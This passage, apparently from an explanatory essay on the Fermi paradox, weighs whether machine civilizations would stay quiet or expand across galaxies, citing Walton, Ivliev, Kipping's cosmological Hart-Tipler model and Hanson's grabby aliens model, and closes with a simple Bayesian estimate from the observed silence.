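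But Walton also points out that every civilization of machines would have to stay at home, and this objection is much harder to answer. Suppose that each civilization independently has a 99% chance of staying quiet for as long as it lasts. If the galaxy has produced ten of them, there is a 90% chance that all are quiet. If it has produced 1,000, the chance is about one in 23,000. For an even chance that all 1,000 are quiet, each would need a 99.93% chance of staying quiet. Quiet machines can therefore explain the silence only if each civilization is almost certain to stay quiet or if such civilizations are quite rare, in which case their rarity is much of the explanation.

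The civilizations might not be independent. If interstellar travel is too dangerous for anyone, or if every lineage of probes suffers Kowald's error catastrophe, all civilizations will stay near home, however ambitious they are. In that case the silence has a physical or technical cause, and we can't infer from it whether machines without natural selection are contemplative.

Ivliev proposes that machines would expand quietly. He cites Sergey Popov's argument, also from 2026, that rational AI might see no point in expansion if prestige and romance were the main reasons for it. Ivliev replies that machines would still want to preserve knowledge and protect themselves against disasters at home. He calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine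 hours. If each successful probe produced two or three more, there could be a million to a billion outposts within a few million years.

Ivliev expects careful machines to limit their own replication, but, as in the colony of quiet machines, any lineage that ignored the limit could eventually outnumber the rest. Expanding quietly therefore requires the same lasting control as not expanding at all, but in many more places. Ivliev concludes that old civilizations with this technology probably never arose close enough to reach us. He treats the absence of their probes as evidence, though a few 10-kilogram objects could be in the solar system undetected.

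### One launch for every million galaxies

If probes can fill a galaxy, some might go on to others. Tipler suggested as much in 1980, and Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, works out how rare launches would have to be for most of the universe to remain empty. His model has only three settings: how often a galaxy produces an expansion that never stops, how fast the expansion moves, and when the earliest one could begin. He lets X be the average number of expansions that would have started in a given galaxy or reached it by now, allowing for the growth of the universe. The fraction of galaxies already full is then

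f = 1 − e^(−X)

If X is 0.1, about 10% of galaxies are full. If it is 0.69, half are, and if it is 6.9, 99.9% are. About 70 times as many launches therefore takes the universe from nearly empty to nearly full. Kipping finds that if the earliest launches were 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, roughly one launch for every million galaxies would have filled half of all galaxies by now. At close to the speed of light, one for every billion would be enough.

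These figures make it even harder to explain the silence by supposing that civilizations don't want to expand, because that would have to be true of every civilization in a million galaxies. Kipping calls relying on every civilization to behave the same way the "monocultural fallacy". However, the figures assume that probes can cross the much larger gaps between galaxies and that expansions never stop, and no one has shown that either is possible.

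In the "grabby aliens" model, which Robin Hanson and colleagues published in 2021, expanding civilizations fill space and prevent new ones from evolving there. A civilization like ours could then appear only before they arrive, which would help explain why we appeared so early in the history of the universe. The model's calculation relies on the "hard steps" theory, in which intelligent life has to pass through several very unlikely stages. Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged that theory.

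Both models imply that our own existence is weak evidence that expansions are rare. If no one like us can evolve in a full galaxy, everyone who asks the Fermi question lives in an empty one, even if nearly all galaxies are full. Looking at other galaxies gives better evidence, but only if full ones look different from empty ones and the expansion is fairly slow. Ignoring the growth of the universe, an expansion that started a billion light-years away and moved at a tenth of the speed of light would be visible for nine billion years before it reached us, compared with only about ten million years at 99% of the speed of light.

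The simplest explanation is that there are no machines to see. Hanson wrote in his 1998 paper that nothing known in astrophysics is puzzling if a star system is extremely unlikely to start a wave of colonization. Life might hardly ever begin, or hardly ever become intelligent. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that we know so little about these chances that we could quite plausibly be alone in the observable universe.

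Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that space contains no machines, only quiet ones, or expanding ones. We would expect silence in the first two cases. If expanding machines would leave the sky silent only 1% of the time, the silence reduces their probability from 33% to about 0.5% and raises the other two to just under 50% each. The silence is therefore strong evidence against expanding machines, but it doesn't show that quiet ones exist. Nor does it show whether selection would drive our own successors into space, because if nobody has built such machines before, selection has had nothing to act on.
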